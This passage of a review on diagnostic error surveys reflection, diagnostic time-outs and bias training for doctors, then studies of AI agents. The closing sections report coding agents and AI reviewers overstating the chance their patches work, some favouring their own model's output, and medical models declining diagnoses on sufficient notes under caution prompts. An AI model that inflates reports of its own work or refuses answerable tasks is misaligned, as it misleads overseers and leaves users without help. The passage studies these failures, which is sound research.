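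In the SLOW trial, whose confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 1.5 cases, a g of 0.20 would mean about 0.3 more correct diagnoses out of ten. That gain is within the trial's confidence interval, so SLOW could have the average benefit that Staal and colleagues found even though the group using it scored slightly lower. An experiment that assigns each participant to one of two groups needs about 390 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small. The 29 studies averaged 94 participants each, so many would have missed it.

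An earlier review, *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making* (Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth, 2019), found a larger benefit for reflection. It covered 44 studies of many kinds, and those of guided reflection showed an effect size of 0.38, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.52. At that size, the average person who reflects does better than about 65% of those who do not.

Structured reflection may work better than other tools, but the two intervals overlap. In some of the reflection studies, participants practised reflecting during training, so part of the benefit may come from learning about the diseases. The evidence was also weak. According to Monash Health (2020), an Australian health service, the reviewers considered the results "clear and likely to be true" in only 5 of the 44 studies.

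Neither pooled figure separates the errors participants corrected from the right answers they changed to wrong ones. The experiments also often use cases that participants mostly get wrong. Participants got about 30% right in the SLOW trial and about 45% in the Canadian study of speed. The benefit may therefore not carry over to doctors whose diagnoses are mostly right.

### Time-outs with real patients

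In *Implementation of diagnostic pauses in the ambulatory setting*, Huang, Kriegel and colleagues (2018) tested a pause at a primary care practice in Boston. When a patient came for an urgent visit within two weeks of a previous one, the record system sent the clinician a prompt to reconsider the diagnosis and a short survey. Over two phases totalling nine months, clinicians received 135 prompts and responded to 82 (61%). They reported taking new actions as a result of 13% of the prompts.

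The researchers checked the patients' records six months later and found that the diagnosis differed from the original working diagnosis in 13% of cases. The two 13% figures may not refer to the same patients. Some of the new actions may have been useless tests, and some of the changed diagnoses may reflect an illness that developed later. The pilot had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the prompts prevented any errors.

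The Brigham and Women's team also measured diagnostic errors. It introduced its time-out together with a risk score and a questionnaire for patients about their diagnosis. *An EHR Integrated Intervention to Prevent Diagnostic Errors in Acute Care* compares 339 patients before the programme with 336 after it. The estimated error rate fell from 20.9% to 16.5%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The odds ratio was 0.84, with an interval from 0.48 to 1.47, so the programme could have done anything from halving the odds of an error to increasing them by almost half.

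AHRQ's *Improving the Safety of Diagnosis and Therapy in the Inpatient Setting* gives a more favourable odds ratio of 0.75 for the same study and describes it as a 25% reduction in risk. The published error rates imply a reduction of 21%. The study's design has more serious problems. The "before" period ended in March 2020 and the "after" period began in January 2021, so the pandemic changed both the patients and the hospital. The doctors who judged whether errors had occurred had also taken part in the programme. The team introduced all three tools together, so even a clear improvement would not have shown how much the time-out contributed. AHRQ reports that the researchers recommend trials that compare groups over the same period, for example by randomly assigning whole wards or hospitals.

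Other hospital pilots have been too small to measure accuracy. In *Diagnostic Reboot*, doctors reconsidered the diagnosis if it was still uncertain after 24 hours. The leading diagnosis was eventually ruled out in 3 of 7 patients (43%), compared with 13 of 25 controls (52%). We can learn almost nothing from so few patients. The measure is also hard to interpret, because ruling out the leading diagnosis is an error if that diagnosis was correct.

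### Who calls the pause?

A doctor who feels sure of a diagnosis has no obvious reason to stop and reconsider it. *Bold and Wrong*, from CRICO, the malpractice insurer for Harvard's hospitals, describes a 2013 study in which Meyer and colleagues asked 118 general internists in the United States to diagnose two easier and two harder written cases online. The internists got 55.3% of the easier cases right but only 5.8% of the harder ones. Their average confidence hardly changed, at 7.2 out of 10 for the easier cases and 6.4 for the harder ones. More confident doctors also asked for fewer additional tests, so they were less likely to find evidence that they were wrong.

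A doctor's doubt is still some evidence that a diagnosis is wrong. In the experiment by Monteiro and colleagues, residents changed about 13% of their wrong or partly right diagnoses but only 2% of their right ones. If doctors who are right 90% of the time felt doubt at those rates and paused only then, they would pause over about 13 wrong diagnoses and 18 right ones in every 1,000 cases. To do more good than harm, a pause would have to be more than about 1.4 times as likely to correct a wrong diagnosis as to spoil a right one. If they paused over every case, it would have to be more than nine times as likely. But doctors who paused only when in doubt would miss the other 87 wrong diagnoses, because they would feel confident about them.

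A rule based on outward signs, as Ely and colleagues suggested, can help with some of them. A 2026 review, *Delayed diagnosis of selected thoracic and mediastinal conditions in young adults*, gives the example of a patient whose supposed asthma does not improve with treatment. The doctor should then ask whether the patient really has asthma before adding another drug.

However, the event that triggers a pause may come too late. Almost any rule would have required a pause when the ranger returned to the emergency room, but by then he had already had his heart attack.

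Rules for when to pause may also be poor at picking out the wrong diagnoses. In the urgent-care pilot, the diagnosis changed in 13% of cases, which is within the 10 to 15% error rate that Ely and colleagues give for diagnosis in general, though the two figures measure different things. In the Brigham and Women's study, the error rate before the programme was 21.9% among patients who had a warning event, such as an unplanned transfer to intensive care, or who died within 90 days. This was barely above the 20.9% for all patients. Harmful errors were more common in this group, so a pause after such an event might still prevent more harm than a pause at random. The rule in *Diagnostic Reboot* has a different weakness, because it applies only when someone already considers the diagnosis uncertain.

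In the initial version of the Boston risk score, the record system added up factors such as a recent hospital stay, a transfer from another hospital, three or more specialist teams, a primary language other than English and a new need for oxygen. A score from 2 to 5 gave a yellow flag with advice to consider a time-out, and a higher score gave a red flag with advice to take one. The doctor's confidence did not affect the score, so a doctor who felt certain could still get a red flag.

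Garber and colleagues compared the score with expert judgement in ten patients and found that it gave an appropriate flag in seven. In six, the score stayed the same during the hospital stay although the experts thought the risk of error was rising. One of the six was a 65-year-old man with unexplained abdominal pain who got worse and died within 12 days; the experts thought his flag should have changed from green to yellow or red. The team then added data that arrive during the stay and gave each factor its own weight. In *Development and Piloting of a Real Time EHR Based Predictive Algorithm*, Lam, Dalal and colleagues say a next step is to compare the predicted risks with errors found by reviewing records. Even an accurate score would only be a suggestion to pause, and Garber and colleagues warn that overconfident clinicians may dismiss it.

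Someone other than the doctor can also call the time-out. *Leveraging diagnostic timeouts to foster interprofessional communication* (Bowen, Demeritt and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which nurses on a 48-bed children's ward could do so. A nurse who sees that a child is not improving can question a diagnosis the doctor considers settled. Nurses called 13 time-outs in six months. Six led to further investigation and two to a higher level of care, but the researchers did not report whether diagnoses became more accurate.

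The nurses may have seen more reasons to pause than they acted on. In a survey of 90 nurses before the pilot, 28% (about 25) said that at least one of their patients in the previous eight weeks would have benefited from a time-out. There were 13 time-outs in the following six months. Several nurses may have been thinking of the same child, but some may have been reluctant to challenge a doctor.

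## Does training experts about cognitive bias reduce their errors?

A rule or a colleague can make a doctor pause, but doctors make most diagnoses without either. Cognitive debiasing aims to give them the habit of checking their own reasoning.

### What a debiasing course teaches

Most courses start with the two-process account of thinking and the names of common biases. Students then learn forcing strategies, which are rules that make them consider something they would otherwise skip. A doctor might always ask "What else could this be?", or rule out the most dangerous explanation before accepting a harmless one. Another technique, considering the opposite, is to look for evidence that the first impression is wrong. Some courses add practice with feedback, for example on a simulated patient whose symptoms suggest the wrong disease. Ginsburg (2025), in *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, describes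 a lecture for first-year emergency residents that covers the theory, the common biases, the situations that make them more likely and the strategies for countering them.

*Cognitive debiasing 1* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013) lists eleven questions that can warn a doctor of a risky situation. The questions include whether the diagnosis came from a nurse or another doctor, whether it was simply the first one that came to mind, and whether the doctor is tired or dislikes the patient.

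They also illustrate anchoring with a case. A 55-year-old man came to a walk-in clinic near closing time after four days without a bowel movement. He also had lower back pain and tingling in his legs. The doctor examined him briefly, found some tenderness above the pubic bone, attributed this to a full bladder and prescribed a stronger laxative. That night the man could not urinate. He had cauda equina syndrome, in which something presses on the nerves at the base of the spine. Surgeons operated immediately and he recovered, but he could have permanently lost bladder control.

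Bayes' rule gives the amount by which the extra symptoms should have changed the doctor's mind:

odds after the findings = odds before × (chance of the findings with compressed nerves / chance of the findings with constipation alone)

Suppose the doctor starts by thinking that one such patient in 50 has compressed nerves, which is odds of 1 to 49, and that the back pain, tingling and tenderness together are 50 times as likely with compressed nerves as with constipation alone. The odds become 50 to 49, or about an even chance. A doctor anchored on constipation explains each symptom away and might treat the findings as only 5 times as likely, which raises the odds to only 5 to 49, or about 9%.

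Considering the opposite should lead this doctor to notice that constipation doesn't explain the tingling. Asking about the worst case could help even if the estimate stayed at 9%, because a 9% chance of permanent bladder damage justifies a scan. But a doctor who had never learned what tingling legs can mean would underrate the findings and reach the same 9% without any bias.

Knowing about anchoring is only the first of four steps in correcting it. The doctor also has to notice it at the time, decide to act and find the right alternative. Someone who managed each step 70% of the time would correct only about 24% of biased diagnoses (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

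Croskerry and his colleagues acknowledge that little research supports the techniques. Their companion paper, *Cognitive debiasing 2* (2013), lists nine kinds of forcing function, a broad term that also covers checklists and statistical prediction rules. They have no published example for four of the nine, including the rule to exclude the worst case.

### Bias or missing knowledge?

Croskerry and many others think that biased reasoning causes a large share of misdiagnoses, and that medical schools should teach students to recognise it. Much of their evidence comes from reviews of past errors, such as the one by Graber and colleagues, in which faulty reasoning was common and inadequate knowledge was not. Yamashita, Tago and colleagues (2024) reason in *Effects of a 60-Minute Lecture About Diagnostic Errors for Medical Students* that if doctors' errors rarely come from insufficient knowledge,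 even students who have never worked as doctors might benefit from a lecture on error.

Geoffrey Norman, Jonathan Sherbino and others disagree. In *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues argue that diagnostic skill depends mainly on knowledge. In their view, fast thinking comes mostly from experience, and neither fast nor slow thinking can produce a diagnosis the doctor does not know. By Norman's count, only 15 of 213 studies of cognitive bias in health care dealt with its role in diagnostic error, and those 15 covered seven biases.

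Norman's side also doubts that reviewers can identify bias after the event. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) gave 37 physicians eight written cases and a list of biases to look for. According to EMOttawa Blog, an emergency medicine site, the physicians came from a society devoted to improving diagnosis, and each case had two diagnoses that were about equally likely. The ending implied that the doctor had been right in half the cases and wrong in the other half.

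The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases per case when the doctor in the case seemed to have been right and 3.45 when the doctor seemed to have been wrong. They also could not agree on which biases were present. Their agreement never rose above 0.044, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Reviews of known errors therefore probably exaggerate the role of bias. But the experiment doesn't show that the biases are imaginary. Croskerry and colleagues link a single lapse, accepting the first diagnosis that comes to mind, to anchoring, availability, premature closure and "search satisficing" (ending the search after finding one answer). Two reviewers could therefore notice the same lapse and label it differently. This overlap is still a problem for a course that teaches doctors to recognise a particular bias and apply the matching remedy.

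The direct evidence that missing knowledge causes errors is also mixed. Senior residents usually make fewer errors than junior ones, but among practising doctors most studies find that accuracy falls slightly with age. EMOttawa Blog reports that doctors who think of the right diagnosis within the first few minutes end up right 95% of the time, compared with 20% for those who don't. Norman could say that the doctors who missed it didn't know the disease well enough to think of it, while Croskerry could say that they had anchored on something else.

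The same problem affects *Reducing misdiagnoses and cognitive errors using virtual patients and automated feedback*, a teaching project in which 1,066 medical students completed 12,400 simulated cases. Students averaged 1.0 cognitive errors per misdiagnosed case and 0.56 per correctly diagnosed case. They also spent less time on the patient's history when they got the diagnosis wrong. Haste could explain this, but so could knowing too little about the disease to ask the right questions.

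Norman accepts that bias and missing knowledge probably both contribute to errors, and that existing research cannot establish how much each contributes. Trials can at least show which kind of training reduces errors.

### Scores on questions about bias

Training helps people avoid biased answers on tests. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covered 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants and 383 effect sizes. It pooled 160 of those effects, from 41 studies, to compare training with control conditions and found a Hedges' g of 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39). The average trained student would therefore do better than about 60% of untrained students.

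The true effect may be smaller, because every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias in its methods and there were some signs of publication bias (trials with disappointing results staying unpublished). Some habits of thought also seemed hard to change, such as judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles a familiar type.

A single training session can raise scores on tests of bias. In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Morewedge and colleagues had people play a computer game or watch a video about biases that included anchoring and confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Both reduced bias on later questions, but the game, which gave players practice and personal feedback, worked better.

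Evaluations of medical courses on cognitive bias often test only whether doctors know about biases and can recognize them. Reilly, Ogdie and colleagues (2013) taught 48 second-year residents about bias and diagnostic error over a year. The residents did better on a written test than third-year residents who had not taken the course, but they spotted an average of only 2.6 of the 8 biases in videos of clinical scenes. Neither test measured whether they made better diagnoses.

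In *The Misdiagnosis Tracker* (2025), 65 final-year students in London spent six weeks analysing 20 diagnostic errors. Their average self-rated awareness of bias rose from 2.9 to 4.5 out of 5, and their confidence in their diagnostic reasoning rose from 3.0 to 4.4. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers did not test diagnostic accuracy. If the students' diagnoses did not improve, the course made their calibration worse.

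### Do trained clinicians make fewer errors?

*Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues, 2014) tested a 90-minute seminar modelled on Croskerry's teaching. The participants were 191 final-year medical students in Ontario on a four-week emergency medicine placement. The seminar covered two biases, search satisficing and availability, and students practised strategies against both on X-rays and ECGs. More than three weeks later, the researchers hid six test cases in the students' final examination.

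| Test cases | What the researchers counted | Trained (145 students) | Untrained (46 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two problems present | Student looked for the second | 52% | 48% |
| Only one problem present | Student reported a second that was not there | 64% | 77% |
| Uncommon disease resembling a common one | Student gave the right diagnosis | 45% | 45% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The cases with only one problem help check whether a course that teaches people to keep looking also teaches them to find things that are not there. There was no sign that it did. But students in both groups reported a second problem when there was none more often than they looked for one when it existed.

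The trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 20 percentage points or more, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. It was also not randomised, since the first eight groups of students to arrive had the seminar and the next three did not. Sherbino and colleagues suggest that novices may already reason slowly and deliberately, so the seminar would have few faulty intuitions to correct. If so, experienced doctors might gain more from it than students.

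Supporters of bias training blame its mixed results more on the trials than on the idea. *Teaching Critical Thinking* (2019), which argues for such training, calls the results so far mixed and the studies methodologically limited. Before Sherbino's trial appeared, Croskerry and colleagues had warned that one-off training was unlikely to work. This is a fair objection to a 90-minute seminar, but it isn't evidence that a longer course would succeed.

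Some trials have had better results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial by Jenkins in which mental health professionals who learned about cognitive errors and debiasing then made fewer errors than others on written cases about bipolar disorder in children. *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* reports that final-year students who had learned about biases did better than a control group on five cases. Both studies used cases built around common biases, which gave the training a good chance to help. In the ECG experiment by Sibbald and colleagues, however, trainees with a checklist about bias did no better even on the ECGs chosen to provoke bias.

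Reviews disagree partly because they group different methods together. A 2016 review by Lambe and colleagues covered 28 studies of ways to improve the reasoning of doctors and trainees. Guided reflection was the most consistently successful, across five studies, and the reviewers also credited forcing strategies with improving accuracy. They thought the field was close to being able to recommend such methods to educators. *Debiasing health-related judgments and decision making* (Ludolph and Schulz, 2018) found that most of the methods it reviewed were partially successful.

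*Debiasing and Educational Interventions in Medical Diagnosis* (Tung and Melchiorre, 2022) reviewed 17 studies. Eight reported better diagnostic accuracy, five reported no improvement and four measured something else. Six of the eight studies that taught people about biases reported improvements, but the review discusses alongside them a 2020 trial by Mamede and colleagues that taught residents about diseases, not bias. Only 30 of the roughly 1,530 participants in the 17 studies were attending physicians, the fully trained doctors who supervise residents, so the review provides very little evidence about experts.

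### Learning to tell similar diseases apart

In *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020) tested whether better knowledge of diseases could protect doctors from this bias. In a two-hour exercise, 91 second-year residents at eight Brazilian teaching hospitals worked on cases of either diseases that cause chronic diarrhoea or diseases that cause jaundice. They reflected on each case in a structured way, picked out the findings that distinguish one disease from another, and compared their answers with those of experts.

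A week later, in what looked like a separate study, each resident read a case of either inflammatory bowel disease, which causes diarrhoea, or viral hepatitis, which causes jaundice. All of them then diagnosed six new cases, three resembling inflammatory bowel disease and three resembling hepatitis, but all six patients had something else. Availability bias might therefore lead a resident who had just read about hepatitis to mistake another cause of jaundice for it.

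The table shows the average scores, from 0 to 1, with half marks for partly correct answers.

| | After reading a misleading case | Without a misleading case |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases the resident had studied | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Diseases the resident had not studied | 0.24 | 0.36 |

After a misleading case, residents scored 0.16 higher on diseases they had studied (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.27). They also gave the misleading diagnosis half as often, averaging 0.30 times in three cases compared with 0.60. Without a misleading case, the difference in scores was only 0.05, which chance could explain.

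The paper also compares residents whose training matched the misleading case with those whose training did not. Their overall scores, 0.38 and 0.33, did not differ significantly. This does not show that the training had no overall effect, because every resident had studied one group of diseases, so both averages mix studied and unstudied cases. Averaging the rows of the table instead gives about 0.4 for diseases the residents had studied and 0.3 for the others.

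This trial gives some support to both sides of the dispute. One misleading case was enough to cause errors, as Croskerry would expect, and knowledge of the diseases prevented most of them, as Norman would expect. But no group took a course on bias, so the trial cannot show that teaching about diseases works better than teaching about bias. The written cases also supplied all the relevant facts, which a doctor with a real patient has to find.

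The protection applies only to the diseases in the exercise. Each group of diseases takes two hours, so covering the 46 complaints for which Ely wrote his lists would take 92 hours, without any repetition. That is feasible over several years of training, and Mamede and colleagues point out that trainees can do the exercises without a supervisor. The researchers expect experienced doctors to benefit less, because they probably already know more of the distinguishing features.

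### Months later and outside the classroom

Few medical trials can show whether the benefits last. Mamede and colleagues tested residents one week after the training, and doubt that a single session would protect them for long. None of the 17 studies in Tung and Melchiorre's review had a long-term follow-up. The better evidence comes from outside medicine. Morewedge and colleagues tested their participants again at least two months after the game or video and found that much of the improvement remained. But the follow-up used the same kinds of question as the first test, and such questions give participants a strong hint that the test is about bias.

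In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) gave 290 graduate students a debiasing game and, separately, a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, without telling them that the two were connected. The course timetable determined whether students played the game before or after solving the case. Those who played first were less likely to choose the worse option, which a person would reach by looking only for evidence in its favour.

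This is the most encouraging evidence that training can carry over to a decision that does not look like a test of bias. But it covers only one bias and one classroom exercise, and who was trained first depended on the timetable rather than random assignment. The students also needed no specialist knowledge beyond what the case supplied, unlike a doctor making a diagnosis.

Medicine has almost no comparable evidence. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* notes that most studies of how clinicians think have used experiments or simulations. One exception is *The effect of cognitive debiasing training among family medicine residents* (Smith and Slack, 2015), which tested a workshop where residents learned to recognise biases and practised forcing strategies. Supervising doctors assessed the residents during real clinic visits, 85 before the workshop and 58 after it.

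The supervisors agreed with the resident's diagnosis in 74% of visits before the workshop and 78% after it. Residents recognised their own risk of bias in 51% of visits before and 57% after, and supervisors noticed a bias that the resident had missed in 12% before and 9% after. Chance could explain all three changes. The only significant improvement was in the share of residents with an acceptable plan for dealing with a risk they had recognised, which rose from 84% (36 of 43) to 100% (33 of 33).

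A better plan could protect a patient even when the diagnosis stays the same, as could the added precautions in the SLOW interviews. But there was no comparison group, and residents improve with ordinary experience. Agreement with a supervisor is also an imperfect measure of accuracy, since both doctors can be wrong.

The study was too small to show even whether agreement had improved. If each visit were independent, the rise from 74% to 78% would be compatible with a true change anywhere from a fall of about 11 percentage points to a rise of about 18. If a course cut diagnostic errors from 12% to 10% of patients, a trial would need at least 3,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, by the formula used earlier for surgical deaths. Someone would also have to establish the correct diagnosis for every patient.

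## Do AI agents make confident errors, and does telling them to reconsider help?

A course on cognitive bias takes hours of a doctor's time, and nobody knows how long its lessons last. The developer of an AI agent can put similar advice in one sentence of the agent's instructions, which the agent reads at the start of every task. As with doctors, the advice can help only with errors that the agent could correct by thinking again.

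### Estimates before, during and after the work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested how well coding agents predict their own success. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the same 100 tasks, drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines of code across four files. Automated tests then checked whether each patch, or proposed code change, worked.

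A separate instance of the same model estimated the agent's chance of success at several points. Before the work, it could read the task and the existing code but not run or change anything. During the work, it saw the agent's progress after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. After the work, one reviewer judged whether the finished patch was correct, while another was told to look for bugs first.

| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate before the work | Estimate three-quarters of the way through | Ordinary review afterwards | Bug-finding review afterwards |
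|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

Most of the mistakes were overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks put it below 30%. These confident errors resemble those of the internists who stayed almost as confident on cases that nearly all of them got wrong. Agreement between models did not make their predictions reliable. Before the work began, all three made the same pass-or-fail prediction on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

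Agents' confidence estimates fell as the work went on, by about as much on tasks they solved as on tasks they failed. Claude's estimates fell by an average of 46 percentage points on successes and 38 on failures. The decline is therefore weak evidence that an agent has noticed it is in trouble, and a rule that stopped the agent whenever its confidence dropped sharply would probably have discarded good work at least as often as bad.

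An overconfident reviewer could still be useful if it gave failed patches lower estimates than working ones. Kaddour and colleagues measured this with a statistic called the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(success rated higher than failure) + ½ × P(both rated the same)

A coin toss scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. Ordinary reviews after the work scored 0.58 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.55 for Claude. Estimates made before any code existed scored slightly higher, at 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64 respectively, even though the estimator had less information.

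Seeing a plausible patch may anchor the reviewer. One task was to add a dark-mode option to a web browser. Before the agent started, the estimator gave it a 45% chance of success, because the agent would need the exact name of a setting in the underlying Chromium software and had nowhere to look it up. The reviewer that saw the finished patch said its logic seemed sound and gave it an 82% chance, but the patch failed.

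However, 100 tasks are too few to establish the pattern. For Claude, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and from 0.42 to 0.67 afterwards. The intervals overlap heavily and both include 0.5, so neither estimate was clearly better than chance. Halving their width would take about 400 tasks. The difference was in the same direction for all three models, but they worked on the same tasks, so their agreement is weaker support than three independent experiments would give.

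### Lower estimates or better ones?

Asking the reviewer to find bugs brought its estimates closer to the truth. In one task, the search function of an online library catalogue was leaving out an identifier. The agent wrote a one-line patch that added the identifier to the fields the search fetches, and the ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of being right. The bug-finding reviewer gave it 25%, because it traced the data further and found that a later function would drop the new field before returning the result. The patch failed. Ordinary reviewers gave 72% of failed patches at least a 70% chance of being right, compared with 45% for bug-finding reviewers.

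But a reviewer could produce that fall by lowering its estimate for every patch. Subtracting 15 points from each estimate would bring an overconfident reviewer closer to the truth on average, without making it better at telling which patches to reject. To get better at that, it has to lower its estimates more for failed patches than for working ones. The table shows how much the bug-finding prompt lowered the estimates for each kind.

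| Model | Fall for working patches | Fall for failed patches | *p*-value of the difference | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, bug-finding review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

For GPT, the prompt simply lowered every estimate. Platt scaling, a statistical correction that adjusts stated probabilities using known results, calibrated GPT's ordinary reviews better than the bug-finding prompt did. But good calibration alone doesn't make a reviewer useful. A reviewer that gave every GPT patch a 35% chance would be almost perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone decide which patches to reject.

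For Gemini and Claude, the prompt may have helped the reviewer separate good work from bad, but chance could explain both differences. Gemini solved only 22 tasks, so a few working patches could change its result. The bug-finding review also cost more, at $0.52 per task versus $0.23.

Favouritism towards their own model's work can't fully explain why reviewers are lenient. Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini judge each other's patches on 25 tasks. GPT gave its own patches an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%. Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%, and favouritism can't explain such high confidence in another model's work. Both judges preferred GPT's patches, perhaps because they were better, since GPT solved more of the 100 tasks. Favouritism may still have added to GPT's confidence in its own work.

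None of these reviewers could repair a patch, so the experiment measured whether they noticed errors, not how many they would have corrected. The agent was right only 35% of the time, so by the formula from the start, a check would fix more answers than it spoiled if it were more than about half as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one (0.35/0.65 = 0.54).

### Answering when no option is right

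An agent can also be wrong because its information does not support any answer. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, tested this with 990 multiple-choice medical questions. Of these, 500 came from MedQA, whose questions follow the style of US licensing exams, and 490 came from AfriMed-QA, which draws on medical schools across Africa. They removed the right option from half of the questions and told five models to choose the best answer or abstain if no option was appropriate.

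A second version of the instructions added a safety rule telling the model to abstain unless it was highly confident that one option was clearly correct, because "it is always safer to withhold judgment than to guess". The table shows how often each model chose an answer when the right one was missing.

| Model | MedQA, ordinary prompt | MedQA, safety prompt | AfriMed-QA, ordinary prompt | AfriMed-QA, safety prompt |
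|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% | 68% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% | 82% | 66% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% | 73% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% | 53% | 45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% | 74% | 48% |

On average, the models answered about 70% of these questions with the ordinary prompt and 48% with the safety prompt. Grok 3 improved the most, but it also got fewer of the answerable questions right. The other four models' accuracy on answerable questions fell by an average of only 1 percentage point.

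Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often a question has no right answer. Let *G* be the fall in wrong answers to unanswerable questions, *L* the loss of accuracy on answerable ones, and *u* the share of questions that are unanswerable. If both kinds of error matter equally, the prompt helps when:

u > L / (L + G)

For the four models other than Grok 3, *G* is about 17.6 points and *L* is 1 point, so the prompt's gains outweigh its losses when more than about 5% of questions have no right answer. In the experiment, half of the questions had no right answer.

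The test may exaggerate the problem. Once the best option is removed, the second best may still be sensible, for example when the question asks which medical test to order next. The prompt also asked for the best answer. Unlike an agent, the models had no way to ask a question or look anything up.

Handler and colleagues therefore also used 861 realistic health conversations, with criteria written by physicians. With the ordinary prompt, models gave an inappropriate direct answer in 30% of these on average. With a safety prompt that told them to recommend immediate care for possible emergencies and to admit when they lacked information, the average was 23%. When important information was missing, the average with the ordinary prompt was 81% for cases that seemed harmless and 19% for potentially urgent ones. The models seem to respond much better to signs of danger than to missing information.

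One patient, for instance, described recurring hand tremors without giving context. With the ordinary prompt, Grok 3 gave a detailed list of possible causes and some interim advice before recommending follow-up. With the safety prompt, it mentioned the causes briefly, put seeing a healthcare provider first and explained when to seek emergency care. Its score on the physicians' criteria rose from 0.08 to 0.75.

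The safety prompt did not make the models needlessly cautious in these conversations. When the patient had supplied enough information, the models asked for more or sent the patient elsewhere in an average of 3.5% of cases with either prompt. GPT-5.4 was the judge for most of these figures, and it also had the lowest rate of inappropriate answers among the models. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, agreed with it fairly well.

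### Waiting for more evidence

Caution had much greater drawbacks in a test based on psychiatric records. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) used 1,048 anonymised notes from a Romanian hospital, each divided into as many as five parts, from the first symptoms through the psychiatric examination to other relevant illnesses. Two psychiatrists decided after which part, if any, there was enough information for a diagnosis. Models then saw each note one part at a time and could diagnose, ask for more information or decline to diagnose.

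When simply told to diagnose, the models mostly did so too early, and their early diagnoses were less accurate than those they made on time. When the psychiatrists thought the first part was not enough, GPT-5.4 asked for more information about a quarter of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 more than half the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash less than 10% of the time. Telling the models to wait for sufficient evidence greatly reduced early diagnoses, but they then often failed to make any diagnosis, even when the note contained enough information.

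Models had the same problem when they saw the whole note at once and were allowed to abstain. Most still diagnosed more than 60% of the patients whose notes were insufficient. Mistral 3.1, an open model, did so less often, but it also declined to diagnose nearly 60% of the patients whose notes were sufficient. Both psychiatrists judged 81% of the notes sufficient, so in 1,000 notes with the same mix, Mistral would wrongly decline roughly 480, while at most 190 should be declined. Models that diagnosed fewer insufficient cases tended to decline more sufficient ones. This resembles GPT's result in the coding study, where the prompt made the reviewer stricter about everything.

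The results for insufficient notes are less certain than the rest. The psychiatrists agreed that the information was insufficient in only 9% of cases. They disagreed about another 10%, which a senior colleague settled, so a model that diagnosed one of these may have made a reasonable judgement.

If an agent can order tests, gathering more information is a better option than declining to answer. Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, gave 32 models 20 difficult blood cancer cases. In each of three rounds, a model could request one piece of information at a time before giving a diagnosis and a treatment plan. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68%. Models that obtained more of the available information were more accurate, though this may be partly because better models also make better requests.

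Many models stopped gathering information too soon. They obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, so they missed genetic results that determine treatment. Of 323 diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right in the first round, 212 (66%) were still not fully right in the last. Of the 307 that were right in the first round, 151 (49%) were still right in the last. Wrong diagnoses therefore persisted at about 1.3 times the rate of right ones, though the paper reports nearly twice the rate. The last round also set a higher standard, so a model that had correctly named a leukaemia could lose marks for not identifying its genetic subtype.

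The models' written reasoning gave little sign of these failures, and a reviewer who read only that reasoning would often have found it convincing. The researchers scored it on a scale designed for clinicians, and 91% of the scores reached the level proposed for high-quality reasoning. Telling such a model to think again would get it the missing test results only if it then requested them.

### Warnings about bias

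Advice can also name the error the model should avoid. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested debiasing instructions on three older models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5. One instruction was to think carefully and rely only on objective facts. The effect of the instructions depended on the kind of bias.

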